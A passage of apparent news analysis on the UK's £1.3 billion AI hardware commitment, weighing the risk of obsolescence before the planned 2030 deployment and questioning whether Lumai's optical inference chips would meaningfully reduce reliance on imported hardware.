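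Another risk is that the supercomputer will be out of date when it is finished. The Next Web's *The UK just committed £1.3 billion to AI hardware* gives its planned deployment date as 2030, by which time commercial chips will have improved several times. DSIT says it will adapt the requirements as technology advances, and buying the specialised modules in stages makes that easier. But this flexibility helps mainly with the later £250 million, rather than with the contracts already awarded to Lumai and the other two companies.

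The argument about domestic supply is only partly convincing. Lewis said Lumai's technology could make inference "less dependent on constrained global hardware supply chains", and a British optical engine could replace some imported GPUs. But Nova also contains a conventional processor, memory and an FPGA, and the largest FPGA makers are American. The chips that Iris needs for decode may well be imported too. A successful trial would reduce Britain's dependence on foreign hardware for part of prefill, but much of the rest of the system would still come from the same supply chains.
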